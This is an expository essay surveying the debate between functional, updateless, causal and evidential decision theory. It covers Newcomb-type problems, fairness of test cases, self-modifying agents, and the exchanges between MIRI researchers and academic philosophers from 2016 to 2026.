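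*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the conflict. An agent clever enough to find the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should apparently refuse to pay, but a less clever designer would want to build an agent that pays. The post tentatively proposes that the agent inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't calculate the digit. The agent should use that prior in counterfactual mugging, but calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet on it.

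She needs some arithmetic to work out what her policies will lead to, so she can disregard only part of the mathematics she knows, and the creators' ignorance is an arbitrary place to draw the line. Some LessWrong writers prefer to be updateless about observations but to update on calculations. Under that rule, she pays when the outcome depends on an ordinary coin toss and refuses when it depends on a digit of pi. She also never has a reason to avoid thinking. But someone who justifies updatelessness by saying that an agent should do what she would have committed to beforehand can't easily accept this rule, since she would have committed to paying in both cases.

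In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto agrees that an agent who only wants to maximise expected value according to a given prior should be updateless, but he thinks there are reasons against updatelessness. One is that a bad prior can trap the agent, as in the version of Bomb with a fraudulent predictor. Another is that updateless agents may coordinate badly, since two of them bargaining may each commit to a large demand before learning what the other has committed to.

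### Dai's later doubts

Dai returned to the theory in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He writes that he is "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He thinks MIRI may have made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance, and that more academics might have taken an interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought reveals new problems besides the old one about causal and evidential theories.

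His list includes self-centred preferences, logical updatelessness and a problem about mixed populations. Suppose that most people follow UDT and a fraction c follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma with Twinky's prison sentences. A UDT agent who stays silent serves 1 + 9c years on average. If all the UDT agents confessed, each would serve five years, so silence is better for them as long as c is below 4/9. But the CDT agents confess and serve only 5c years on average. If they make up a tenth of the population, they serve an average of six months, compared with almost two years for the UDT agents.

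Defenders of FDT often argue that its followers end up better off, but here they end up worse off than the CDT agents around them. Defenders can reply that the CDT agents profit only because nobody can identify them, and that a UDT agent couldn't get the same result by confessing, because all the other UDT agents would confess too. That reply is reasonable, but it means we can't choose between the theories just by whose followers do best.

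Dai also asks how humans could use the theory. A UDT agent has access to its own source code, so it can treat the connection between its choice and someone else's as a mathematical problem. People don't have that access, and Dai doesn't know how they should reason about these connections. He says he knows of no definitive solution to any problem on his list. He mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress.

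In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of updateless decision theory and sketch conditions under which an agent that follows one will keep its properties over time.

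## Which decision rule to give a child or a machine

Dai doesn't know how people could use UDT themselves, but a parent or an engineer can still ask which theory a child or a machine should follow. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a beloved daughter. They think everyone, whatever their own theory, can agree that it would be great news if she followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They would therefore find it strange if some other theory were correct and loving parents had to hide its textbooks from her. Schwarz considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime.

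MacAskill thinks FDT mostly answers questions like which decision rule to give a child or a machine. If the two sides differ only in the question they are asking, academics who ask these questions should also arrive at FDT. A few academics have asked them, and their answers differ.

### Four ways to keep score

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring. He cites Joyce, who wrote in 1999 that he was convinced CDT was right about Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares, who wrote in 2020 that EDT was right about it. Neither work gave a measure of performance.

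People in this dispute use at least four measures. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows how far apart they can be.

| Measure | What it compares | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff within the problem | Two agents who can both see the million | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average over a population | Everyone of each kind who meets the predictor | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Expected value by the prior | One agent of each kind, before the prediction | $11,000 | $990,010 |
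| Lifetime payoff | Everything that ever happens to each agent | Depends on which problems she meets | Depends on which problems she meets |

Schwarz prefers the first measure. He would compare theories across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and he expects selfish CDT agents to do better than selfish FDT agents. They will, because CDT is more or less the instruction to do well by this measure. UDT is likewise the instruction to do well by the prior, so neither measure can settle the dispute.

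A population average usually agrees with the prior, but not always. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging tosses a single coin for a million players and it lands tails. Every player who pays loses $100 and nobody receives $10,000, although by the prior, paying was worth $4,950 to each of them. The average also depends on who else is in the population, even though it may look more neutral than the prior because it counts money that people really have. Dai's CDT agents, for example, profit from the UDT agents around them.

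Sjölander proposes judging a decision theory by how well people would do if it were enforced on a whole population, perhaps through education. He shows that under certain assumptions the best theory by this measure is a new one, "personal decision theory", which tells an agent to choose the act that she estimates would give *her* the most utility. He contrasts it with CDT, which he defines by the average effect of an act on everyone. A woman who thinks that smoking harms most people but not people like her might abstain under his version of CDT and smoke under personal decision theory. Many causal decision theorists would reply that CDT was always about the agent's own case, since Lewis's hypotheses were about what depends on *her* acts. Sjölander's question is similar to the parent's, but asked about a whole generation of children, and his answer is defined more like CDT than FDT.

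Such measures also depend on when the lessons take place. As in MacDermott and colleagues' two experiments, teaching pupils to one-box makes them richer only if it happens before the predictor studies them.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The daughter argument is a polite version of evidentialists' taunt to two-boxers in the ordinary Newcomb's problem: "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people, and that a two-boxer never turned down a million, because there was none to take when he chose. Joyce imagines a two-boxer called Rachel who admits she wishes she had been the sort of person the predictor rewards. But she wasn't, so the most she could get was $1,000.

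Lewis has a point about how to compare one-boxers' winnings with two-boxers'. If more patients die in one hospital than in another, the first may admit sicker patients, so we should compare patients who were equally ill on arrival. Similarly, most one-boxers had a full box and most two-boxers had an empty one. Among people with full boxes, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people with empty boxes.

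However, we shouldn't adjust for every difference between the patients. If one hospital gives its patients infections, comparing them only with infected patients elsewhere would hide that fault. A functional decision theorist can say that Lewis makes the same mistake when he adjusts for the contents of the box, because the agent's way of deciding led the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. We should adjust for the contents if we are assessing her act, since they were fixed before she chose, like an illness a patient already had on arrival. We shouldn't if we are assessing her decision rule, which influenced the contents, and the taunt doesn't show which of the two to assess.

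Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could enrich followers of a bad theory without making the theory correct. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But we already know that this theory gives terrible advice elsewhere, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is in dispute, so causal decision theorists can't simply assume that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. That predictor also pays agents for choosing one box, however they reach that choice.

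In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the academic philosopher Preston Greene accepts much of this. He agrees with causal decision theorists that EDT isn't vindicated just because EDT agents get rich in Newcomb's problem, since their success doesn't carry over to other problems. But he wants a closer connection between rationality and success, so he looks for a theory whose followers get rich in Newcomb's problem and also do well elsewhere. He defends comparing theories experimentally, by how well the agents who use them do. This leads him towards Meacham's cohesive decision theory, and he mentions FDT as an improved version of it.

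Greene, an academic, asks which decision rule is most successful and ends up near FDT. This is what we would expect if the two sides differed only in the question they ask. Even so, an experimenter comparing decision rules has to choose which problems to include in the trial, and that choice can determine which rule wins.

### Which problems are fair?

No theory does best in every possible problem. A mind reader might give a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why she takes one box.

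Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. If it means dependence on what the agent can influence, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't affect. He thinks FDT agents may do best in many fair problems on some reading of "depends", but that it would be a peculiar reading made to suit FDT.

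Yudkowsky and Soares raise a difficulty themselves in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. They say Fiona always loses this game, while a CDT agent called Carl might win it. It seems fairer to compare her result with Carl's when he has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

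The difficulty arises even in quite ordinary stories. Schwarz works through one that a reader of his blog suggested. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for a job. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9. She convinces him that she paid him $20 instead of $10 only because she had just read the FDT paper and was so amused to work out that an FDT agent in his position would return the $9.

If Fred follows FDT, he reasons that returning $9 goes with having received $20, which leaves him $11, while keeping the money goes with having received only $10. So he returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. Alice has not looked at how Fred decides, so she isn't punishing anyone for following FDT. She has looked at what FDT agents do, and a CDT agent benefits from that. If she had instead studied whichever theory Fred follows, she would have foreseen that a CDT agent would keep the money, and she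 would have paid him only $10.

| | Alice studied FDT | Alice studied Fred's own theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fred follows CDT | $20 | $10 |
| Fred follows FDT | $11 | $11 |

A defender of FDT will say that only the right-hand column gives a fair comparison, because in each of its rows Fred's own way of deciding determines what he gets. A critic can answer that an engineer building Fred can't change what Alice read, so only the left-hand column matters to the engineer.

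### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is sure that having children would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", there would be a significant chance that he had never been born, so under FDT he should have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents.

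Suppose a life without children is worth 10 to him, a life with children 7, and never existing 0. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his father used the same decision function to decide whether to have children, and that otherwise he would have been born regardless of its output. The output "children" is then worth 7, and "no children" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. He therefore has children and gets 7, while a CDT agent in his position has none and gets 10.

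Several readers object that the story is inconsistent, because someone in the family must have been the first to face the choice. His own existence didn't depend on a father who followed FDT, so he had no reason to have children, and the family should have ended with him. Schwarz replies that he said only that the man has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. CDT and EDT agents can deal with that belief without paradox. The reply is stronger if we add that nobody knows his place in the line. The first man then also thinks that his father may have faced the choice, so he has children too.

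Another reader says the comparison is unfair because the payoffs change with the theory. The FDT agent risks never existing if his function outputs "no children", while the CDT agent risks nothing. The same substitution answers this complaint as in Alice's case. If the father follows whatever theory the son follows, a CDT father who faces the choice has no son. Under the prior, the CDT family's policy is worth 5 to the son and the FDT family's is worth 7.

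But a parent who is wondering what to teach a child already has the child, so a loving father in this family should keep his child from learning FDT. Procreation is therefore a counterexample to the claim that we would always want our children to follow FDT. Such cases are very rare, since few people have reason to think that a parent used a mathematical function to decide whether to have them.

### A causal agent with other desires

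To build an agent that would succeed in a world like ours, Schwarz would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Such an agent stays silent in the prisoner's dilemma because she cares about her clone, and a vengeful streak protects her from blackmailers. Schwarz agrees that situations like these have come up often in our evolutionary history, but he thinks evolution could have dealt with them by changing what our ancestors wanted instead of how they made decisions. For the details he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. He concedes that *purely selfish* agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

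A reader who defends FDT compares thought experiments to unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers run on their code. He says that FDT passes them all, and that giving the agent new desires hides a failed test by blurring the distinction between goals and strategies. Schwarz answers that FDT is not yet specified fully enough to run, and that someone has to decide what counts as a pass. By Schwarz's standard, FDT fails every test in his post.

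Giving an agent desires is an imprecise way to control its decisions. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 from everyone, without predicting how anyone will respond, and does $1,000,000 of damage to anyone who refuses. An FDT agent pays, because refusing would not have prevented the demand. An agent that would rather be ruined than submit refuses, which is a disaster for an engineer who only wanted it to look after her money. But an engineer can give an agent this desire without a theory of subjunctive dependence, which FDT needs and nobody has.

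How much this matters depends partly on how common predictors are. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think these situations are common, and expect AI systems to face them frequently because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. This is a disagreement about facts, which two people with the same theory of rationality could have.

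In a later exchange with a reader, Schwarz came across a case that his own proposal doesn't handle well. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote, and each votes to continue or to divert to the nearest airport. They have the same data and reason alike unless a cosmic ray has affected one of them. This is very unlikely, but if it has happened, it is better to divert. A pilot who follows CDT can reason that her vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, in which case a ray has probably struck and she should vote to divert. Three CDT pilots therefore divert every flight, whereas three EDT pilots would vote to continue. Schwarz calls the result "at first glance, perplexing" and notes that this Newcomb-type problem would be fairly easy to set up.

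Caring more about others would not help these pilots, because they already want the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in which ten voters will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. If each expects the others to stay home, even a perfectly unselfish CDT agent stays home too. For an earlier version of the plane example, with autopilots instead of pilots, Schwarz suggested having each autopilot decide as if the others weren't there. This would work, but autopilots built that way would not be choosing by the causal effects of their own votes.

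### Bets that CDT and EDT agents lose

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a seller who can make money from a CDT agent with a single offer. The seller has two closed boxes, priced at $1 each, and the agent may buy at most one. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would *not* buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

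Since the agent can buy at most one box, the seller must have left $3 in at least one of them. Her probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so she must think at least one box is 50% or more likely to be full. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and buying neither is worth nothing, so she buys one. But the box she buys contains money only if the seller made a mistake, which happens 25% of the time, so her average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent declines the offer, and so does an FDT agent if the seller has modelled her decision function.

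Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier stage. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The agent knows she will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so she pays. The agent is certain to lose 20 cents, although she would have lost nothing if she had turned down both offers.

Causal decision theorists can repeat Lewis's reply that the profits are reserved for people who won't take them. If the seller predicts that someone will decline, she fills both boxes, and that person gives up a certain profit of $2. But this reply is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem. Rachel leaves with $1,000 that she didn't have before, whereas this agent loses money on average and could have avoided the loss by buying nothing. Some causal decision theorists require an act to look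 best even once the agent expects to perform it. This requirement doesn't help the agent, because none of her three options meets it. If she expects to buy one box, buying the other looks better, and if she expects to buy neither, buying either one looks better.

An engineer shouldn't install ordinary EDT instead. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. If the AI follows EDT, an honest researcher with access to its source code can extract money from it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler version, in which a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the rumour is false and she will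 pay, or it is true and she won't.

Once an EDT agent has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 0.4%, someone who always refuses expects to lose 0.004 × $1,000,000 = $4,000. Someone who always pays expects to lose that plus another 0.996 × $1,000 = $996, because she gets a letter whenever the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents refuse. The tickle defence doesn't help the EDT agent, who pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. But an updateless EDT agent refuses, because a *policy* of paying is no evidence about termites.

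FDT does well in both cases, which is part of its appeal to an engineer building an agent, but the engineer still needs a way to program it.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

If a CDT agent could rewrite its own code, it would stop following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares think this disqualifies the theory, because an agent following a correct decision theory should choose to keep following it. But a CDT agent would not switch to FDT.

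Suppose an agent can rewrite itself at noon. One predictor scanned it at eleven and filled a box accordingly, and another will scan it at one. Each is right 99% of the time, and at three the agent will face a Newcomb problem from each. Rewriting itself at noon can influence the later scan but not the earlier one. According to CDT, the best successor therefore takes one box from the later predictor and two from the earlier one. The earlier predictor could foresee this whole plan when it scanned the agent.

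| Agent | Box filled after the eleven o'clock scan | Box filled after the one o'clock scan | Total expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT's successor | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The successor makes similar distinctions in other cases. It cooperates with copies made from it after noon but betrays one made before noon. It refuses blackmailers who studied it in the afternoon but pays those who studied it in the morning.

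This dependence on the time of the change looks arbitrary to a functional decision theorist, because the two predictors are equally reliable and the agent will face the same choice with each. A causal decision theorist can answer that noon is when the agent gained some influence over what the predictors would find. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess, and Joyce in conversation, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way.

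A theory also isn't refuted just because its followers would sometimes do well to abandon it. If a mind reader is about to punish everyone who follows FDT, an FDT agent has an excellent reason to follow another theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is stable "so far as we know" in fair problems, so this argument, like the argument from success, requires an account of which problems are fair.

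The engineer's question doesn't settle the dispute, because the engineer is an agent too, and choosing a program is one of her acts. If she follows CDT and writes the program at noon, she writes the successor, for the same reasons the agent would have. If she follows FDT, and the predictor at eleven worked by modelling what she would write, she writes a program that takes one box from both predictors. So a causal and a functional decision theorist can both ask which program would do best, agree on every payoff, and still write different programs.

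The phrase "great news to hear" obscures this in the daughter argument. A causal decision theorist may well welcome the news that his daughter is a one-boxer, since it means she is probably rich, but it doesn't follow that he should make her one. If he can see what is in the boxes in front of her, he will hope she takes both, whatever they contain.

### One commitment to cover everything

People can't rewrite their code, but they can make resolutions, and the July 2026 proposal to recast the LessWrong theories as cooperation with one's past self relies on this. Everyone agrees that it is sometimes good to commit oneself in advance. The proposal is therefore to make a single "great commitment", as soon as possible, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and ignores blackmailers. Decision theory remains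 the study of which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" is the study of what the great commitment covers, and so of how to make our future selves irrational when that is beneficial.

A causal decision theorist could accept most of this. It extends Parfit's view of rational irrationality to every case at once. It gives functional decision theorists nearly all the behaviour they want, without requiring anyone to believe that they can influence the past.

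It is a tautology that one should now make whatever commitments it is good to make now. The author claims the same for the great commitment, but that commitment also covers whatever it would have been good to commit to *earlier*. Suppose someone makes the great commitment at noon and then meets a predictor who scanned her at eleven. She has to leave $1,000 behind, even though her commitment had no effect on whether the box was filled. A CDT agent would prefer a narrower commitment that covers only predictions made after noon, and making it would turn her into the successor.

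The author knows about this gap and thinks it hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting us closely enough to tell the two commitments apart. That seems right about predictors but less clearly right about Twinky, whose clone already exists when she starts to think about the question. The author accepts that an agent dealing with someone similar but not identical to her also needs to know what would happen if she chose differently, but treats this as a separate problem.

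The author also prefers a different account, and thinks this proposal ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it is meant to leave out. The author says it is an empirical question whether a person could keep the commitment in front of MacAskill's bomb.

Like McClennen's resolute choice, commitment theory also gives people no reason to act if they never made the commitment. Suppose the driver wrongly expects a traveller to pay, and she first reads about commitment theory while queuing at the cash machine. The theory gives her no reason to pay him, but an FDT agent in her place would pay.

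## What each side has said the dispute is about, 2016 to 2026

The July 2026 proposal about commitments was the latest of several conflicting explanations for why philosophers and MIRI's researchers keep disagreeing.

### Reviewers who did not see the problem

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was considering funding MIRI. It asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them its own advisers, to assess three recent MIRI papers. One was about software for checking proofs, and the other two were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has settled yet. None was about decision theory, so the reviews aren't evidence of what experts thought of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not yet published.

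Decision theory did come up in MIRI's reply to an outside reviewer, who had looked at two or three other MIRI papers and liked the general area but was unexcited by the particular problems. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered that MIRI deliberately looks for questions that don't suit established fields, because some of them may be easier than they look. One of his examples was using causal graphs to represent dependence that isn't causal. He called this a strange way to think about philosophical decision theory, but said it had helped MIRI find a simple rule that does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and better than EDT in medical cases like the smoking lesion.

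A convinced two-boxer doesn't see the one-boxers' larger winnings as a problem to solve, so she would not have asked for such a rule. In this respect, MIRI was already asking a different question from hers in 2016.

In another respect, it was asking the same question as the philosophers. Soares describes the whole problem of building an AI as a search for an action that makes f large, where f is a function that scores how good the world will be if the AI takes that action next. According to Soares, we need a theory of logical uncertainty to carry out the search and a decision theory to pick the right f, because f depends on what "if the AI takes that action" means. Causal and evidential decision theorists have been arguing about the same "if" since the 1970s.

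A different reviewer thought progress on counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but not the other way round. Soares disagreed, because he thought two deterministic copies of an AI in a prisoner's dilemma should each be able to reason that if one cooperates, both do, and if one defects, both do. Since one of those actions is mathematically impossible for the copies, he thought a theory of logical uncertainty had to come first. The counterpossibles that philosophers later objected to were therefore part of MIRI's programme before the FDT paper appeared.

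Soares had also written down predictions before the reviews came in. He gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find one of the papers on logical uncertainty "meh", expecting them to accept the mathematics without quite seeing what problem it was meant to solve.

### The referee's two lists

In 2018 Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended inviting a resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz then published most of his report on his blog, listing separately his reasons for thinking the theory wrong and his reasons for thinking the paper not ready to publish.

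He says the paper's failure to convince him did not count against it, since published papers rarely convince him. He thinks a paper should make a significant point, write it up clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. In his view, this one made a significant point but did not meet the other standards. He says it switched between two accounts of what an FDT agent supposes and left out Gauthier and Fisher, whose theories are close to FDT.

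It also treated CDT and EDT as theories that everyone knows to be faulty. Schwarz knows of no case in which he thinks CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed would say the same about EDT. He also thinks some of the criticisms are mistaken. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if an EDT agent is certain she will perform an act, EDT requires her to perform it. Schwarz guesses that their reasoning may have two steps, both of which he doubts: the alternative has probability zero, so its expected utility is undefined, and any number is better than an undefined one.

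On a more technical point, Schwarz disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem for expected utility can easily be adapted to FDT. The theorem requires that when an agent supposes she performs an act, her probabilities stay coherent and she becomes certain of the act. Schwarz argues that FDT violates both conditions. FDT can require her to suppose a mathematical falsehood, he says, which makes her probabilities incoherent. And if she supposes that FDT's output is "refuse the blackmailer", she should expect never to receive a demand, and therefore never to refuse one. The dispute matters to philosophers because theorems like Joyce's let them defend a theory without relying only on intuitions about strange cases.

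Yudkowsky and Soares could fix most items on the second list by citing Gauthier, correcting the passage on EDT and dropping the claim about Joyce. The missing account of counterpossibles is on both lists, and rewriting would not supply it. Even so, Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds. He pointed out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and denied that the editors turned it down because its authors were outsiders.

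People on MIRI's side have largely accepted the complaints about the paper, but the theory has remained in dispute. Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, guessed in 2019 that the complaints about missing literature were "completely legitimate". Another defender of FDT said the paper was badly placed within the philosophical literature because AI researchers had written it and knew that literature less well.

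### A paper that philosophers published

FDT did get into a leading journal when the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, in 2020. The paper presents the same theory and also lacks an account of counterpossibles, so that omission did not by itself make FDT unpublishable.

The case in the title comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him that they have an appointment tomorrow. The man can stay or ride overnight to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be, and such predictions are right 99% of the time. Suppose that surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the man and the ride costs him $1,000. Under CDT, whichever choice he expects to make, the other looks better. If he expects to stay, he is 99% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so riding is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000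 − $1,000 = $989,000 and staying only $10,000. If he expects to ride, he is 99% sure that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying is worth $990,000 and riding only $9,000. An EDT agent compares $10,000 for staying with $9,000 for riding, and stays. An FDT agent does the same if Death modelled his decision function.

If the CDT agent keeps adjusting his beliefs, he settles at 49.95% confidence that Death is in Aleppo. He then values each city at $499,500, although he will survive only about one time in a hundred. In a variant called Dicing with Death, Ahmed lets the man pay to choose his city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, which gives him an even chance of survival. But CDT values the toss at the average of the two cities, so at least one city always looks as good as the toss, and the man won't pay a dollar for it. An EDT or FDT agent would pay up to $489,500. Schwarz also cites this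 case in his report, and says that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets it wrong.

Several things probably made the argument easier for academics to take up. Philosophers had known the case for forty years, and causal decision theorists, including Joyce, had written about what to do when a choice undermines itself, so Levinstein and Soares could start with a difficulty their readers already recognised. Staying in Damascus also doesn't require anyone to leave visible money behind or burn to death. The man learns nothing that he must then disregard, so a reader can agree that he should stay without accepting updatelessness. Levinstein, as a philosopher, also knew what such a journal expects.

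However, publication did not persuade academic decision theorists to accept FDT. In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog wrote that only one of them, Levinstein, accepted it, but has since corrected the post to say that Levinstein doesn't, which brings the count to zero. In his 2024 paper with Isaacs, Levinstein uses FDT as one of several theories that recommend one-boxing, but using them this way doesn't require accepting any of them.

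### "Not playing the same game"

The next long academic response, MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), was also informal. He wrote it after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to find out why the two groups disagreed. MacAskill apologises for its sloppiness, says he isn't much of a decision theorist, and asks readers to take the note as a sign of respect. He mentions only one earlier public discussion by an academic, Schwarz's.

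MacAskill's remark that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT has become the best-known diagnosis of the dispute. He also rejects FDT because it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which he calls one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory. These two objections can be reconciled if we read them as addressing different interpretations of FDT. As a theory of right acts, FDT violates the constraint. The constraint doesn't apply to a theory of which decision procedure an agent should run, but MacAskill thinks FDT is far too tidy for that role, because the best procedure will depend on the agent's surroundings and computing power and won't look like FDT, CDT or EDT.

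In a reply under the note, Demski wrote that he suspected much of the disagreement might be about his view that a decision problem includes how agents come to face it.

People on the LessWrong side quote Paul Christiano's diagnosis more than any other, but they often leave out half of it. Christiano separates two disputes. The first is between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). He thinks almost everyone is uncertain about it, though people in the San Francisco Bay Area may lean towards EDT and philosophers towards CDT, and he counts Yudkowsky on the causal side. The second is about updatelessness, which he sees as mostly a "semantic disagreement" about what the project of decision theory is. Someone building an AI wants to understand decisions well enough to encode them in a machine, while philosophers are more interested in what "right" means. He says most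 causal decision theorists would agree that if they could stop doing what is right, they should.

Shlegeris found Christiano's diagnosis reassuring but wondered whether it was too kind to philosophers. In his public question-and-answer session in November 2019, he asked whether sceptics of updateless theories really agree that nobody should build a CDT agent. A commenter sympathetic to CDT said that he agreed, and that none of the few people he knew with his views wanted to build one. This is a very small sample, but it is what Christiano's diagnosis predicts.

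Shlegeris also offered a diagnosis, borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's writing about quantum mechanics. Some people think that the fundamental equations are real and that tables and chairs are rough descriptions of their solutions, while others think that the tables and chairs are real and the equations are tools. He guessed that decision theorists mostly belong to the second group, and that they are less interested in which theory would have good results if an agent used it and less inclined to expect a simple answer. The comparison may describe a difference in temperament, but it is hard to apply to people who prove representation theorems, and it doesn't settle whether someone facing a bomb should think of herself as a person or as an equation.

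The commenter who leaned towards CDT preferred MacAskill's distinction. He suggested that philosophers use "CDT" to mean a claim about what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers use it to mean a method of deciding. In the philosophers' sense, talking about an agent "using" CDT makes no more sense than talking about an agent "using" deontology.

A defender of MIRI's work rejected this. He said that MIRI's researchers care mainly about the criterion of rightness, and that the theory is called "functional" and not "algorithmic" partly because it specifies which choices an agent should make, however she reaches them. He also denied that a good decision in a brain differs in kind from one in a machine, since the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He added that if someone invented a way to copy minds tomorrow, causal decision theorists would advise the copies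 to betray each other, and the disagreement would no longer look like one about words.

This reply seriously weakens the view that the two sides are merely asking different questions, because it comes from the side that is supposed to have changed the question. The argument that followed also suggests that both men were asking the same thing. The CDT sympathiser granted that his theory sometimes tells people not to follow it, but said the same is true of utilitarianism, which philosophers don't usually reject for that reason. He thought it was worse for a theory to recommend acts that the agent knows will make things worse, as updateless theories do in Bomb. The MIRI defender answered that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to stop obeying the principle against such acts. Each had found a real problem in the other's theory, and the CDT sympathiser said he could offer little more than his intuition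 about which problem was worse.

Someone else then asked whether anything was left to argue about. They suggested that perhaps no criterion of rational choice satisfies every condition we would like, and that we should stop looking for the correct one. They compared this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no way of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. The CDT sympathiser accepted that this might be so, and said the academic literature would then be about a question with no answer.

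### What "FDT" names, and whom "you" names

Some of the confusion comes from the name FDT. In August 2021 Bensinger published *MIRI/Open Philanthropy exchange on decision theory*, a short conversation among people who knew this literature well. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, opened by asking whether anyone knew of a case where FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. His colleague Nick Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion but wasn't sure. Bensinger's introduction defines FDT as an umbrella term for theories like UDT, while Demski says in the conversation that FDT may or may not be updateless, and that the version that updates is basically TDT.

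An academic who asks whether an FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging could therefore get either answer, because a TDT agent refuses and a UDT agent pays. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has complained about this kind of imprecision. She said it was unclear to her whether these theories are yet a rival to the standard ones, or only intriguing ideas that might one day lead to a rival. On her view, the two sides may not yet have a definite disagreement.

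Soares gave a different explanation in October 2022, in notes on Carlsmith's essay about controlling the past. Carlsmith had found something magical in the idea that he could write on a whiteboard light-years away. Soares thought this feeling came from taking "you" to mean one physical copy. If "you" refers to whatever the copies have in common, nothing reaches across space. On this explanation, the dispute is about what the agent is, as the case of the twins suggested, but Carlsmith's argument for cooperating didn't depend on it.

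### The summer of 2026

Three posts within ten days restarted the argument. On 29 June Bentham's Bulldog published a long case against FDT, arguing that decision theories are theories of rationality, and that which dispositions to have and how to program an AI are interesting but separate questions. On this view, FDT's defenders shouldn't claim to have improved on the philosophers' theories if they care only about programming. If they do mean to offer a theory of rationality, they have to defend taking Left in Bomb.

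Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT's defenders ought to explain why the experts are wrong, since nearly all the academics who hear of FDT reject it, while many beginners find something like it attractive. The experts' rejection deserves some weight, but less than its near-unanimity suggests, because few academics have written about FDT at any length. The most detailed criticisms are a referee's blog post and a note by someone who disclaims expertise in the field.

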